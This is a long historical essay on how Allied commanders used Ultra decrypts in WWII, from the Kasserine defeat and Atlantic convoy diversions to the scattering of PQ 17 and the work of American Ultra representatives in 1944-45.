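On 14 February 1943 Anderson released one of Combat Command B's tank battalions to help at Sidi Bou Zid but kept the rest of the command. His headquarters had counted between 90 and 130 German tanks in the battle. The 21st Panzer Division and a separate tank battalion could account for that number, and no one had identified any unit of the 10th Panzer Division there. The staff reasoned that the 10th must still be opposite the French, preparing the real attack. The French general Welvert had argued for sending all of Combat Command B to Sbeïtla, but Anderson's staff would not agree.

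Anderson's staff reasoned carefully, but each step depended on the forecast. Observers under fire on a misty plain could easily have missed half the German tanks, and an officer with no expectation about Fondouk might have blamed the low count on poor visibility. Anderson's staff concluded that the second division was elsewhere, so the attack seemed to confirm the forecast when it should have made them doubt it. Eisenhower's headquarters did not recognize the attack as a major offensive either. Eisenhower left II Corps late that morning and stopped to see the Roman ruins at Timgad on his way to Constantine.

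Evans says Anderson believed that Ultra confirmed what he already assumed about the German offensive. Fredendall did not know about Ultra, and no one was allowed to tell him or Dickson what their superiors' forecast was based on. When the two men disagreed with it, they could offer their own evidence but could not ask how old the decrypts were or whether they came from Rommel's command or von Arnim's.

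On 15 February the Americans counterattacked with the borrowed battalion. Colonel Robert Stack, who commanded the counterattack, understood that he faced about 40 tanks north of the village and 15 to 20 south of it. The Germans let his tanks come within range, opened fire and closed in from both flanks. They destroyed the battalion and captured the battalion commander.

Ultra was only part of the reason for this defeat. Martin Blumenson, whose books shaped the standard account, blamed inexperience, poor equipment and bad doctrine, but Evans points out that Blumenson wrote before the Ultra records were open. Hinsley thinks Ultra had little influence on the fighting in this part of Tunisia, because so little of it was available. He is judging how much Ultra helped, and a few decrypts could still have done harm if Anderson and Mockler-Ferryman relied on them too much. Howe thinks the 1st Armored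 Division could have been a formidable opponent if its commanders had concentrated it, but more than half its medium tanks were waiting for an attack at Fondouk.

### Kasserine and the change of intelligence chief

The Allies retreated to the next mountain ridge, the Western Dorsal, and on 19 and 20 February Rommel's troops fought their way through the Kasserine pass, from which one road led north to Thala and another north-west towards Tébessa. *The Enemy Is Turned Back*, another chapter of Howe's history, describes Rommel as hesitant that night. He had not yet decided what to do, so no codebreaker could have read his intentions. He sent patrols along both roads and prepared for a counterattack. Late the next morning a reconnaissance unit reported only small American forces ahead, and he ordered an advance on both roads without waiting for reports from the air.

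Combat Command B was finally released and stopped the Germans on the Tébessa road, about four miles short of their objective. At Thala, British tanks held on with heavy losses until American artillery arrived after driving more than 800 miles. Rommel soon withdrew.

Eisenhower asked the British to replace Mockler-Ferryman, and Brigadier Kenneth Strong took over. Harry Butcher, Eisenhower's naval aide, recorded in his diary that Mockler-Ferryman was replaced because he relied heavily on Ultra and had misread the messages about where the attack would come, mistaking the real attack for the feint. Eisenhower had grounds for the change, but he had approved the dispositions himself the day before the battle, and Anderson had defended the same forecast after the fighting began.

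### Two kinds of reliability

In his explanation, Butcher does not suggest that the messages were false. Deutsch considers Ultra the one source that the Allies never had serious reason to fear the Germans would use to deceive them. Ultra was reliable in the sense that its messages really were what one German officer wrote to another, but this did not guarantee that the Germans would do what the messages led readers to expect.

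Suppose that a staff is 99 per cent sure a decrypt is genuine, and that the general who wrote it carries out 60 per cent of his plans without changing the time or place. The chance that he will attack as described is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59 per cent. Removing the last doubt about the message would raise the figure only to 60 per cent. Almost all the uncertainty is about what the general will do, and a staff can reduce it only by studying him and his situation.

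A genuine message can mislead in several ways. A general may disobey his orders, as Rommel did in 1941, or change his mind, as he and von Arnim did on 9 February 1943. The writer may also have slanted his report to influence his own side. In December 1942 Churchill told General Alexander that he was discounting the enemy's "natural tendency to exaggerate his difficulties" in order to get more supplies. Deutsch writes that Göring would never understate what his air force could do, and that Rommel would never overstate his resources. A reader could correct for this only if he knew who had written the message and why.

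Officers who received Ultra could easily come to trust forecasts based on it as much as its factual reports. Nearly every day they read where a division was, how many tanks it had or when a ship would sail, and later evidence usually confirmed these details. Decrypts about a coming offensive were much rarer, so a staff might have only two or three past cases, including Alam Halfa, by which to judge its forecasts. Secrecy made the problem worse, because the officers whose patrols might have contradicted a forecast often did not know what it was based on.

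On 28 February, less than a week after Rommel left Kasserine, a decrypt showed that he would attack Montgomery's army at Medenine, in southern Tunisia, with three panzer divisions. Montgomery had only one division there, so he rushed up the New Zealand Division and 400 tanks along 200 miles of a single paved road. Rommel attacked on 6 March with about 140 tanks, left 52 of them on the field and called off the battle that evening. Gilbert treats this as a triumph for Ultra. Hinsley agrees that the decrypts gave good notice but does not think they were decisive, because air reconnaissance and field intelligence were also giving Montgomery adequate information.

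## Orders sent to convoys without reasons

In Tunisia, General Fredendall did not know what his superiors' forecast was based on, but he heard the forecast and could argue with it. By contrast, the Admiralty often radioed the officers in charge of a convoy only a new course, without telling them what lay on the old one. These orders saved a great many ships in 1941. In July 1942 the Admiralty sent the Arctic convoy PQ 17 another order without a reason, and the officers who received it guessed the reason wrongly.

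### Steering convoys round the U-boats

A convoy had two commanders. The commodore, often a retired admiral, directed the merchant ships from aboard one of them, and the escort commander directed the warships. Neither could see far beyond the horizon. The U-boats waited in long patrol lines across the likely routes, and their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, moved them by radio from his headquarters ashore.

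The Submarine Tracking Room, part of the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, kept a chart of the U-boats at sea. Its staff used decrypts, direction-finding bearings, sightings and reports of attacks to estimate where each boat would be when the next convoy passed. If a convoy was heading for a patrol line, the Admiralty sent it new positions to steer through. A modest turn was enough if the order came early. A convoy making eight knots covers 384 miles in two days. If it steers 30 degrees off its old course for that time, it ends up 192 miles to one side and loses only about 50 miles of progress, or six hours.

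Commodores had little reason to ask why they had been told to change course. Convoys also changed course to avoid ice and storms, and naval officers knew that shore stations could take bearings on a U-boat's transmissions. An escort commander who received an estimated U-boat position could assume that it came from one of these bearings, and sometimes it did. The Admiralty therefore did not need to invent an agent or send a special flight to explain the order.

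The commodore could seldom check the order afterwards either. If he met no U-boats, he could not tell whether the diversion had saved him or the old route had been empty too. But a needless detour delayed him only a few hours. His ships stayed together with their escort, and the Admiralty could change the course again the next day.

Bletchley broke the German navy's Enigma at the beginning of June 1941. Hinsley calculates that U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June. From July to December the average was 120,000 tons, although Germany had more U-boats at sea. He gives an estimate that diverting convoys saved about one and a half million tons, or 350 ships. The fall in monthly losses accounts for only about 970,000 tons of this over the six months, and the rest depends on how much the additional U-boats would otherwise have sunk.

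Hinsley credits the success of these diversions entirely to Ultra, but some of the ships arrived safely because fewer U-boats were looking for them. The Germans moved 21 U-boats, a third of their operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in the second half of 1941. In November, when losses fell to 62,000 tons, they had temporarily withdrawn all their boats from the north Atlantic.

### The lost cipher of 1942

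On 1 February 1942 the Germans introduced a four-rotor Enigma for their U-boats (Vego, 2016, *The Destruction of Convoy PQ17*). Bletchley could not read the new Atlantic key until December. The Tracking Room went on estimating U-boat positions from bearings, sightings and attacks, and from what its staff had learned about the boats' habits while they could read the messages.

The officers at sea probably could not tell that anything had changed. A diversion based on a decrypt and one based on an informed guess both reached them as a list of positions. They could notice only whether they met more U-boats, and for months they saw little change in mid-ocean because Dönitz had concentrated his boats off the American coast. When the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, losses rose steeply. An escort commander could attribute this to the growth of the German fleet, which was part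 of the reason.

He might also have met U-boats because the Germans had read his orders. Vego records that German codebreakers broke the Allied convoy code in March 1942, and that almost all orders to U-boats from June to November were based on their work. Dönitz could receive a decoded signal within 24 hours of its transmission. A message sending a convoy away from one patrol line could therefore help him place another line in its path.

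The Admiralty could hardly have warned convoys that its estimates were now poorer. If it had sounded less confident in its signals just after 1 February, a German reading them could have worked out that the old U-boat cipher had been the source. The Germans were reading enough convoy signals to make this a real danger.

After Bletchley broke the new key in December, sinkings fell again until the end of February 1943, even though the number of U-boats on patrol kept growing. By March there were so many that the Admiralty could no longer find routes around them.

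### PQ 17 and the *Tirpitz*

PQ 17 sailed from Iceland on 27 June 1942 with 36 merchant ships and three rescue ships. The merchant ships were carrying 594 tanks, 297 aircraft and more than 4,000 vehicles to the Soviet Union. The route ran north of Norway to Archangel, and in midsummer the ships would have no darkness to hide in.

Commodore J. C. K. Dowding directed the merchant ships. Commander Jack Broome led the close escort, which included six destroyers. Rear Admiral Louis Hamilton followed nearby with four cruisers, two of them American. Admiral John Tovey, who commanded the Home Fleet, stayed further west with two battleships and an aircraft carrier, out of reach of the German airfields.

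The greatest danger was the battleship *Tirpitz*, which had sailed from Trondheim with the heavy cruiser *Hipper*. Two more large ships, the *Scheer* and the *Lützow*, had come from Narvik. The new U-boat key did not affect intelligence on the big ships in Norway, because they used an older cipher that Bletchley could usually read, with gaps of four to 48 hours. Decrypts had already revealed the outline of the German plan, which was to make the main attack between 15 and 30 degrees East. By the evening of 4 July the convoy was at nearly 29 degrees East.

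Before the convoy sailed, Admiral Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, told Tovey by telephone that he might order it to scatter if *Tirpitz* came out. *A Bloody Business* (Liardet, 2026), a review of a recent book on the convoy, reports that Tovey was horrified and said it would be "sheer bloody murder". Tovey wanted to turn the convoy back towards his battleships and draw the Germans after it. The Admiralty's written instructions allowed for a temporary reversal, but Hamilton knew nothing of the call about scattering.

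### 4 July, hour by hour

The following sequence comes from the two fullest accounts, Vego's article and *Home Waters and the Arctic*, a chapter of Stephen Roskill's official history (1956). Roskill could not mention Ultra when he wrote it.

| Time | In London | In the Arctic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 04.50 | | A single aircraft torpedoes the American ship *Christopher Newport* |
| 09.00 | | *Tirpitz* reaches Altafjord, in the far north of Norway |
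| 11.00 to 17.00 | An accident to an aircraft leaves a gap in the patrols off Norway | |
| About 12.30 | The Admiralty allows Hamilton to go beyond 25 degrees East | Tovey tells him to leave at that line unless the Admiralty assures him that he cannot meet *Tirpitz* |
| 18.09 | | Hamilton reports that he will leave at about 22.00 |
| 18.39 or 19.30 (accounts differ) | The Admiralty tells Hamilton to stay, because further information may arrive shortly | |
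| About 19.00 | The intelligence centre learns that Bletchley has broken the cipher settings for the 24 hours to noon | |
| 19.18 | A signal tells Tovey that *Tirpitz* arrived in Altafjord that morning | |
| About 20.30 | Pound opens a staff meeting | Some two dozen torpedo bombers hit three ships, two of which the escort has to sink |
| 20.31 | A decrypt shows that *Tirpitz* had not sailed by noon | |
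| 21.11 to 21.36 | Pound sends three signals | |
| 22.15 | | Broome passes the order to scatter to Dowding |
| 22.30 | | Hamilton turns west |

### Why Denning thought she was still in harbour

Commander Norman Denning, who tracked the big German ships for the Operational Intelligence Centre, had wanted to add a sentence to the 19.18 signal telling Tovey that the evidence indicated *Tirpitz* was still in Altafjord. The signal was sent without that sentence after a discussion with Pound.

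Denning had no message reporting that she was at anchor. He argued from what he would have expected to see if she had left:

- German headquarters ashore sent a steady stream of signals to heavy ships at sea, as they had in March when *Tirpitz* hunted an earlier convoy, PQ 12. German radio traffic since noon had shown nothing unusual.
- The Germans would have warned their U-boats to keep clear of the convoy. The latest decrypt, a message sent at 11.30, instead told the U-boats that there were no German surface ships in their area and that British heavy ships were their main targets.
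- Destroyers would have gone ahead of *Tirpitz* to search for submarines. British and Soviet submarines off North Cape had reported no sightings.
- The Germans did not know where Tovey's carrier was, and they had mistaken one of Hamilton's cruisers for a battleship. Denning thought they would not risk *Tirpitz* until they knew what she might meet.

Pound went to examine the evidence himself that evening. Vego writes that he went to Bletchley, but Liardet places the visit in the Operational Intelligence Centre, where Denning worked. In Vego's version, Pound asked short factual questions and gave Denning no chance to explain his reasoning. "Can you assure me that Tirpitz is still at anchor in Altafjord?" he asked. "No," Denning replied. "I shall have information only after the Tirpitz has left." He added that he expected to learn of her sailing within four to six hours of it, and that she was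 unlikely to sail in the next few hours.

Pound asked for proof of a kind Denning's sources could rarely provide. An aircraft over the fjord could have photographed the ship, but a patrol had just failed. Bletchley had also not yet broken any messages sent after noon, so for the nine hours before Pound's first signal, Denning could see how much the Germans were transmitting but could not read it.

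Denning's superior, Jock Clayton, agreed with him, as did Hinsley at Bletchley. The Admiralty had ignored Hinsley's warning from German radio traffic before the loss of HMS *Glorious*. Clayton came back from Pound's meeting at about 21.30 and said that Pound believed *Tirpitz* had sailed and could reach the convoy by 02.00. His staff persuaded him to go back and argue that she had not. By then two of the three signals had gone out, and Pound would not change his mind.

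Pound's demand for an assurance made sense for the cruisers. Tovey had used almost the same test at midday, when he told Hamilton to leave unless the Admiralty could rule out a meeting with *Tirpitz*. Hamilton had already planned to go at about 22.00, so the order at 21.11 brought his departure forward by less than an hour. But Pound then applied the test to the merchant ships, which would be in far more danger without an escort than the cruisers would be on their own.

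### Three signals in 25 minutes

The first signal, at 21.11, read "Cruiser force withdraw to westward at high speed." The second, at 21.23, ordered the convoy to disperse and make for Russian ports "owing to threat from surface ships". The third, at 21.36, read "Convoy is to scatter."

None of the signals indicated whether *Tirpitz* had left harbour. Roskill calls the phrase about surface ships practically meaningless, because that threat had existed for days. Hamilton and Broome looked for meaning in everything else about the signals, and each detail seemed to support the same conclusion.

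| Detail of the signals | How it looked at sea | Why London had sent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They followed a promise of further information | This was the information, and it was bad | No one had learned that *Tirpitz* was at sea |
| The cruisers were to leave "at high speed" | The Germans were close | U-boats were gathering on the cruisers' route home |
| "Disperse" became "scatter" within 13 minutes | The danger had grown | Someone had corrected a technical term |
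| The third signal had a higher priority than the second | Minutes mattered | Apparently a drafting mistake |

In naval usage, ships ordered to disperse broke formation and steamed at convenient speeds towards the same destination, so they stayed fairly close together for some hours. Ships ordered to scatter took different bearings at once, following a scheme in the convoy's instructions. Pound's staff had wanted the ships to scatter from the start. The officers who read the signals could not know this, and saw a moderate order followed almost immediately by a drastic one.

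It was reasonable for them to assume that the order meant a heavy German ship was nearby. Vego finds only one earlier case of an Allied convoy being ordered to scatter, in November 1940, when the *Scheer* was about to attack convoy HX 84. They were also right that London had better information than they did, but London had nothing more to tell them about whether such a ship was nearby.

### What Dowding, Broome and Hamilton did

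The convoy had just fought off a heavy air attack and its crews were confident. Dowding was so surprised by the order that he asked Broome to repeat it. He then obeyed, and the merchant ships scattered in perfect order.

The signals contained no instructions for Broome's six destroyers. Broome expected a battle, so he took them to join Hamilton's cruisers, where their torpedoes might be useful against *Tirpitz*. He left two submarines near the convoy to attack the German ships and told the remaining small escorts to make their own way to Archangel. He described leaving the convoy as the hardest decision of his life.

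Hamilton took the cruisers south of the convoy, between the merchant ships and the direction he expected the Germans to come from, and then west at 25 knots, hoping to lead the enemy onto Tovey's battleships. At 01.15 he sent a message to the ships he had left, expressing his distress and saying that the Germans had succeeded in "concentrating a far superior force in this area". He had no report of such a force and had inferred it from his orders, but anyone who received the message would have taken it as fact because it came from an admiral.

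Lower down, people knew even less. Owen, who was navigating officer of the destroyer *Ledbury*, recalls in *The Scattering of Convoy PQ17* that those on her bridge knew only that they were to turn round, leave their station and catch up with the cruisers. They expected to see *Tirpitz*'s masts at any moment, and the engineers drove the ship so hard that the paint on her funnel blistered. The captain sent for four German airmen he had rescued two days earlier and told them what he expected to happen. The prisoners insisted that none of the big German ships were at sea or likely to be. They were right, but Owen never found out whether they had information or just a low opinion of their navy.

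As the hours passed without an attack, Hamilton and Broome grew puzzled. Broome felt sure that someone would order his destroyers back. On the afternoon of the 5th he signalled to Hamilton, "I am always ready to go back", which he meant as a hint. Hamilton still thought a large battle might be coming and kept the destroyers. Tovey did not discover that they were with the cruisers until 18.30, nearly a day after they had left the convoy.

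*Tirpitz* sailed at around midday on the 5th, about 14 hours after the order to scatter. Hitler had refused to risk her until the Germans located the British carrier, and he gave permission only that morning, after an aircraft found Tovey's fleet hundreds of miles away and steaming west. Allied submarines and aircraft soon sighted her. The Germans intercepted the sighting reports and called her back at 21.32, by which time their aircraft and U-boats were sinking the scattered ships.

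A few of the small escorts partly reversed the order on their own initiative. Lieutenant Leo Gradwell of the trawler *Ayrshire*, a barrister in peacetime, led three merchant ships about 20 miles into the ice, where their crews painted the upper works white. After nearly two days he brought them out, and all three eventually reached port.

### Why the counts of lost ships differ

The disagreement is mostly about which ships to include. Vego lists the 36 merchant ships by name. Two turned back early because of accidents and damage, 22 sank and 12 reached the Soviet Union. Adding the oiler *Aldersdale*, which was there to refuel the escorts, makes 23 ships lost, and adding the rescue ship *Zaafaran* makes 24.

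Roskill's daily figures also add up to 22 merchant ships, but his summary gives 23 losses from "the convoy" and only 11 survivors. He probably counted the oiler among the losses but left her out of the original 36. *Pound Another View* (1957), a review of his history in the Spectator, gives 13 arrivals out of 37 ships. The 13 matches his 11 survivors plus two rescue ships. Liardet gives 22 losses from a final total of 33, while Vego's total is 34 after the two early returns.

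The Germans sank three merchant ships before the order to scatter and 19 after it. The 22 ships took 430 tanks, 210 aircraft and 3,350 vehicles down with them. The attacks killed 153 merchant seamen, and the Germans lost only five aircraft. The Allies sent no further convoy to northern Russia until September.

### The defence of Pound

Pound had to decide without knowing where the most dangerous German ships were. The latest decrypt showed where *Tirpitz* had been at noon, and she could reach the convoy from there in about ten hours. If she had sailed that afternoon, she could arrive in the early morning with *Hipper* and *Scheer*. The Admiralty expected them to overwhelm the cruisers, the escort and the convoy. Tovey's battleships were about 230 miles from the convoy and could not arrive in time.

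Pound could not safely wait for proof either. Vice Admiral Henry Moore, the Vice Chief of Naval Staff, pointed out that the ships would have less room to scatter as they went further east. Convoy HX 84 suggested that scattering could work, since the *Scheer* had sunk only five of its ships, including the single escort. Pound also did not know about Hitler's restrictions, which would have kept *Tirpitz* in harbour that night.

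Some explanations of Pound's decision are less convincing. On 1 August he told the Cabinet that the Admiralty had received intelligence on the night of 3 July that *Tirpitz* had slipped past the submarines and could attack on the morning of the 5th. Roskill reports that postwar research did not confirm this. Churchill later guessed that Pound had wanted to protect the two American cruisers, which were serving under British orders for the first time in an operation of this kind. Roskill found no support for this in the Admiralty's investigations or in the memories of Pound's staff. It would also explain only why the cruisers left, not why the convoy scattered.

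### The case against him

The Spectator's reviewer, who had served in destroyers, complained that Pound had acted on "negative instead of positive intelligence". Pound had dismissed Denning's case because it depended on an absence of German signals, but he had no sighting or message placing *Tirpitz* at sea. He acted as if she had left harbour because there was no proof that she was still there.

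Meanwhile there was no doubt about the threat from aircraft and U-boats. They had been attacking PQ 17 for days and had sunk only three ships, because the merchant ships and escorts protected one another. HX 84 had faced no aircraft or U-boats when it scattered, and its ships had far more ocean to spread out in than those of PQ 17, which had the ice to the north and the German airfields to the south.

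By a rough calculation, scattering made sense only if the probability of a surface attack was above about 54 per cent. There were 31 merchant ships left. If Pound's fear is taken at full value, *Tirpitz* would have sunk them all had she come. If she did not come, the convoy might have lost another five by staying together, judging by PQ 16, which had lost seven on its whole voyage in May. With *p* as the probability of an attack, the expected loss from staying together was 31*p* + 5(1 − *p*) ships. Setting this equal to the 19 ships actually lost after scattering gives the figure of 54 per cent. Including the escorts that might also have sunk would lower that figure, and assuming that some merchant ships would escape *Tirpitz* would raise it.

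Pound could not know in advance that 19 ships would sink, though Tovey's reaction on the telephone had given him some warning. He still needed to ask whether an attack was more likely than not, but he asked whether Denning could rule one out. An officer who began the evening thinking a sortie as likely as not, and who expected a sortie to produce some sign by nine o'clock four times out of five, would have lowered his estimate to about one in six when no sign came.

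He could also have taken the less drastic step of turning the convoy back towards Tovey for a few hours, as the Admiralty's instructions had envisaged, and then resuming its course if *Tirpitz* stayed in harbour. Like an Atlantic diversion, this would have taken mainly extra time and fuel. The ships would have stayed within reach of aircraft and U-boats for longer, but with their escort. No later signal could reassemble the convoy once it had scattered over hundreds of miles.

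Accounts differ on whether anyone told Pound this at the meeting. In Liardet's account, Pound's advisers opposed the order before he called for a signal pad and wrote it himself. Roskill found that those present remembered it differently. Denning always regretted not arguing more forcefully, but junior officers in the navy of 1942 did not press contrary opinions on the First Sea Lord.

### One more sentence

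If Pound had sent the same orders and added that no one knew whether *Tirpitz* had sailed, Dowding would probably still have scattered the convoy, because the command left him no choice. The warship commanders would probably have acted differently. Vego thinks that if Hamilton had known the Admiralty had no better information than he did, he would have stayed in a covering position until the merchant ships were well spread out. Broome took his destroyers away because he expected an immediate battle, and he would have had much less reason to leave otherwise.

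It is harder to say how many ships this would have saved. Tovey thought the destroyers could have helped materially in defending the merchant ships and rescuing survivors if they had returned within a reasonable time. Vego doubts they would have reduced the sinkings much, since six destroyers could not protect some 30 ships steaming in different directions.

Roskill goes further and considers it "beyond doubt" that the convoy and escort would have stayed together if the Admiralty had explained its grounds. But he assumes that the Admiralty would have sent a proposal, which the commanders could have rejected. Tovey likewise told the Admiralty to send information and, if it wished, a recommendation, but to leave the decision to "the fellow on the spot". An explanation would have helped Dowding far more if he had also been free to act on it.

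The Admiralty could have included the missing sentence without endangering the secret. The British were openly flying patrols off Norway, so a warning that the German ships had moved north and might come out would have revealed nothing about codebreaking. The Admiralty wrote such a message that night, when it needed Soviet help and had to explain why. At 03.22, less than six hours after the order to scatter, it told the British naval mission in Moscow that the German ships were believed to be using a base in the Altafjord area, and gave air reconnaissance as the source.

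At 02.38 Tovey received an even plainer statement, an Ultra message that it was "not repeat not known" whether the German heavy ships had left Altafjord. Hamilton and Broome had not been told this, and Tovey did not know that Broome's destroyers had left the convoy. The destroyers were with Hamilton, who still believed that the enemy was near. By then his force and the destroyers had been steaming away from the merchant ships for about four hours and were roughly 100 miles to the west.

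When Tovey complained, the Admiralty answered that leaving the choice to the escort commander would have meant "putting an unfair responsibility on to an officer of Commander's rank". Broome still had to decide what to do with the destroyers, and did so believing that *Tirpitz* was about to appear.

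## American armies in France and Germany, 1944 to 1945

Under General Marshall's letter, each American headquarters that fought from Normandy into Germany had an Ultra representative whom the commander could ask about the intelligence. Hamilton and Broome had no such officer to tell them what the Admiralty knew about *Tirpitz*. After the German surrender, the representatives wrote informal reports on their work, and a compiler drew these together in the synthesis held by the NSA as SRH-006.

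The synthesis is the main source on how American commands used Ultra, but in it the representatives describe their own usefulness. The compiler warns that some conclusions come from only one or a few men, and he did not try to judge whether the American system worked better than the British one. None of his ten "typical" examples of Ultra's use in operations is a failure, so they do not show how often a representative misread a signal or a general ignored one.

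### The representatives

Some 28 officers served as representatives in Europe at some point. Only two were regular soldiers. Lawyers were by far the largest group, and the others included teachers, reporters, an engineer and a corporate executive. DVIDS, the US military's media service, profiles one of the lawyers, Gardner. He was 35, had worked for the Department of the Interior, and took a commission in 1943. He then trained at an intelligence school in Maryland, spent a few months in the Pentagon and learned to handle Ultra at Bletchley.

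Some representatives thought this was enough preparation, but others wished they had known more about tactics and the organisation of the German army, or had spent some time as ordinary soldiers. According to a visitor's report that USCIB reprints, officers in the Mediterranean all agreed that Ultra needed men with wide experience of ordinary combat intelligence. One of them, Luard, thought Ultra could mislead an inexperienced officer as often as it could enlighten him.

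A representative worked in a private office, often a guarded tent or a van, and kept his papers in a small safe. Each morning he briefed the recipients for 15 to 30 minutes on the past day's signals. Some representatives found they had to put on a "show" to hold the generals' interest, though less so as the generals came to value the material. During the day recipients could come to his office and read the messages in detail. He worked seven days a week and was practically the only man on the staff whom no one could relieve. He kept elaborate card indexes and maps so that he could answer questions at once, although he used no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the entries.

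His position on the staff was awkward. Because he did not formally belong to the command, he could more easily enforce the security rules on officers who outranked him, and representatives who thought their intelligence sections incompetent were glad of the distance. But colleagues wondered about a newcomer with a locked room that generals visited every day. Cover titles such as "GAF Specialist" (for German Air Force) and "Russian Liaison" did not always satisfy them, and at several commands jealousy hampered the work. The representative at Sixth Army Group suspected that a French liaison officer had a good idea of what was going on, but the man was "too much of a gentleman" to ask.

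### The garrison at Brest

In 1944 the US Ninth Army had orders to capture the port of Brest, in Brittany. An Ultra representative joined the army near Rennes, went through the Ultra messages, and told the commander and the head of intelligence that estimates of the garrison from other sources were 50 per cent too low, which, taken literally, meant that Brest held twice as many Germans as the staff believed. A count of prisoners proved him right within a week. After that, according to the NSA synthesis, Ultra "always had a receptive audience" at Ninth Army.

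Counting prisoners was a good test because it let the staff check two incompatible estimates without relying on either source. But it tested only a report of the enemy's current strength. In Tunisia, Anderson's staff had good reason to trust decrypts about where German divisions were, but still misjudged where those divisions would attack. Success at Brest also could not build trust in Ultra among those at Ninth Army who did not receive it, because they did not know where the higher figure had come from.

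Some commanders followed Ultra against their own inclinations. At the end of 1944, the general in charge of the 9th Tactical Air Command wanted to attack the German air force and had little interest in defending his own airfields. Because of serious indications in Ultra, his staff persuaded him to send up patrols at dawn and to post pilots with the anti-aircraft gunners to help them recognise aircraft. When German fighters attacked two of his airfields early on New Year's Day, American aircraft were already in the air to meet them. The precautions were easy to take, so he could agree to them without being certain of a raid.

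The commander of the US Seventh Army took a larger risk in southern France in August 1944. Two days after his troops landed, Ultra indicated that the Germans were withdrawing from the region. Chasing them would leave his right flank open to an attack from the Alps. He saw nothing in Ultra to suggest that the Germans there would do anything but defend, so he pursued, and had fuel and vehicles unloaded before everything else. His troops blocked the German escape route at Montélimar. The German 19th Army fought its way out but lost all its heavy equipment.

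The general relied partly on the absence of a warning, as Denning had when he argued that *Tirpitz* was still in harbour. The general's decision was probably easier than Pound's, because he could have turned some of his troops back if the Germans had attacked from the Alps.

### Passing Ultra to people who could not know about it

Representatives also had to keep non-recipients from working with a false picture of the enemy. The easiest way was to check the summaries that uninformed colleagues had drafted for the corps. A representative vetoed or amended anything he knew from Ultra to be wrong.

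Adding information was harder. One representative, whose army served for a time under Montgomery's army group, wrote supplements to the regular intelligence reports. He used facts he knew to be correct from prisoners, patrols and other ordinary sources, and filled the gaps with pieces of Ultra presented as speculation or reasoning.

A report by the representative at Ninth Air Force, reprinted by USCIB, describes how this worked with intercepted radio traffic. When German jets began to operate on the western front, the staff noticed from the traffic that ordinary fighters always took off at the same time and stayed in the rear, but could not tell why. The representative knew from Ultra that the fighters were protecting the jets during take-off and landing, so the staff could issue this explanation as a "guess". At other times the staff traced a German unit by direction-finding to an area with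 several airfields, and the representative could tell them which one it was using.

Intelligence officers in Italy also hid what they learned from Ultra by listing it among other possibilities. If they knew only from Ultra that a particular German division was moving to the front, they could write that the Germans needed reinforcements and name five available divisions that might come, including the right one. Once another source confirmed the move, they could say which division it was. Until then, a corps commander who thought the five equally likely would give the right one a 20 per cent chance, while the officer who wrote the report was almost certain of it.

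An officer who did not receive Ultra could misjudge such reports. If a staff's guesses kept turning out right, he might trust its next guess just as much when no decrypt lay behind it. He might also count the same evidence twice. Eisenhower's headquarters circulated a weekly list of fuel and ammunition dumps to attack, which the Ultra representative at First Tactical Air Force found almost completely reliable because it followed Ultra so closely. Ninth Air Force also suggested targets through ordinary channels, and these usually matched what the representative would have chosen from Ultra himself. An officer unaware of the link to Ultra could easily have thought that two independent sources agreed. The representatives do not record anyone making either mistake, but an officer who made one would have had trouble discovering it.

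Hatch, in *Overlooked, Forgotten, Misunderstood*, argues that commanders near the front did not really need Ultra. A division commander mainly wanted to know what the enemy was doing just beyond his horizon. Small interception units travelling with the troops could tell him much of this by breaking the simpler ciphers the Germans used near the front. The argument probably holds for most days, and Ultra often could not keep up with a fast-moving battle. It is weaker for the rare nights when a decrypt warned of an attack on one particular division.

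### Marburg, Essay and the ammunition factories

Three of the examples in the NSA synthesis show how differently Ultra could reach the men who acted on it.

Early one morning a signal reported a large group of German vehicles in woods near Marburg, in central Germany. The representative passed it to the chief of staff and the head of intelligence at the tactical air command concerned, and they ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. The pilot came back and reported a huge concentration of vehicles. The command then diverted a nearby squadron of fighter-bombers, and by evening pilots claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks and armoured cars. This figure may be too high, because pilots could easily overestimate the damage from the air. The fighter-bomber pilots did not have to trust a hidden source, because another pilot had just seen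 the target. His flight checked the decrypt and concealed it, as the Maryland's flight over the *Duisburg* convoy had done.

In Normandy, an American fighter wing captured a German pilot who said that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The wing's intelligence officer, who did not receive Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, so he reasonably recommended bombing Lessay at once. But the representative at the command above him remembered an Ultra message that placed German fighters at Essay and nearby Lonrai. He also knew from Ultra that the Germans had dug trenches across the field at Lessay and ploughed it up.

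His headquarters advised the wing not to bomb Lessay, without giving the main reason, and sent an aircraft to photograph the area the prisoner had described. The photographs showed airfields at Essay and Lonrai, and a third at Barville that had not yet appeared in Ultra. They also gave everyone evidence they could discuss openly. The next day the Americans attacked all three airfields.

The bombing of two ammunition factories was harder to explain without revealing Ultra. In March 1945 a German army group asked for the whole output of both factories, which were in the north. The German commander-in-chief in the west refused, saying that they made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the western front. The Allies knew of the factories but had never bombed them, not realising their importance. When the Ultra representative at Ninth Air Force showed the decrypt to the director of operations,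 the director immediately decided to destroy them. His aircraft did so within hours and, as cover, also bombed two or more similar targets nearby.

Like the pilots whom the British had sent after Rommel's tankers, the bomber crews had to trust their superiors' judgment that these targets mattered more than others. The crews sent to targets that the Americans had chosen as cover were risking their lives partly to hide the reason for the raid. The synthesis does not give their losses or the number of people killed on the ground at those targets.

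### Using Ultra too much

The representatives used Ultra mostly to choose between conflicting reports from other sources, and did not think its main value lay in attacks like these. After the fighting in the Saar, for example, most people believed that two German armies had practically ceased to exist, but because of Ultra the commander of Sixth Army Group was prepared for them to form a new line quickly. At Colmar, in Alsace, agents kept reporting large German forces. The Americans knew from Ultra that these reports were wrong, so they left most of Seventh Army free to prepare its next offensive.

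One representative warned that it was easy to lose touch with what other sources were producing and assume that Ultra would provide everything. He wrote that Ultra was not a "neatly packaged replacement for tedious work with other evidence". Mockler-Ferryman had lost his post in Tunisia for relying on it too heavily, and when the Germans attacked in the Ardennes under radio silence in December 1944, Ultra gave the Allies no clear warning.

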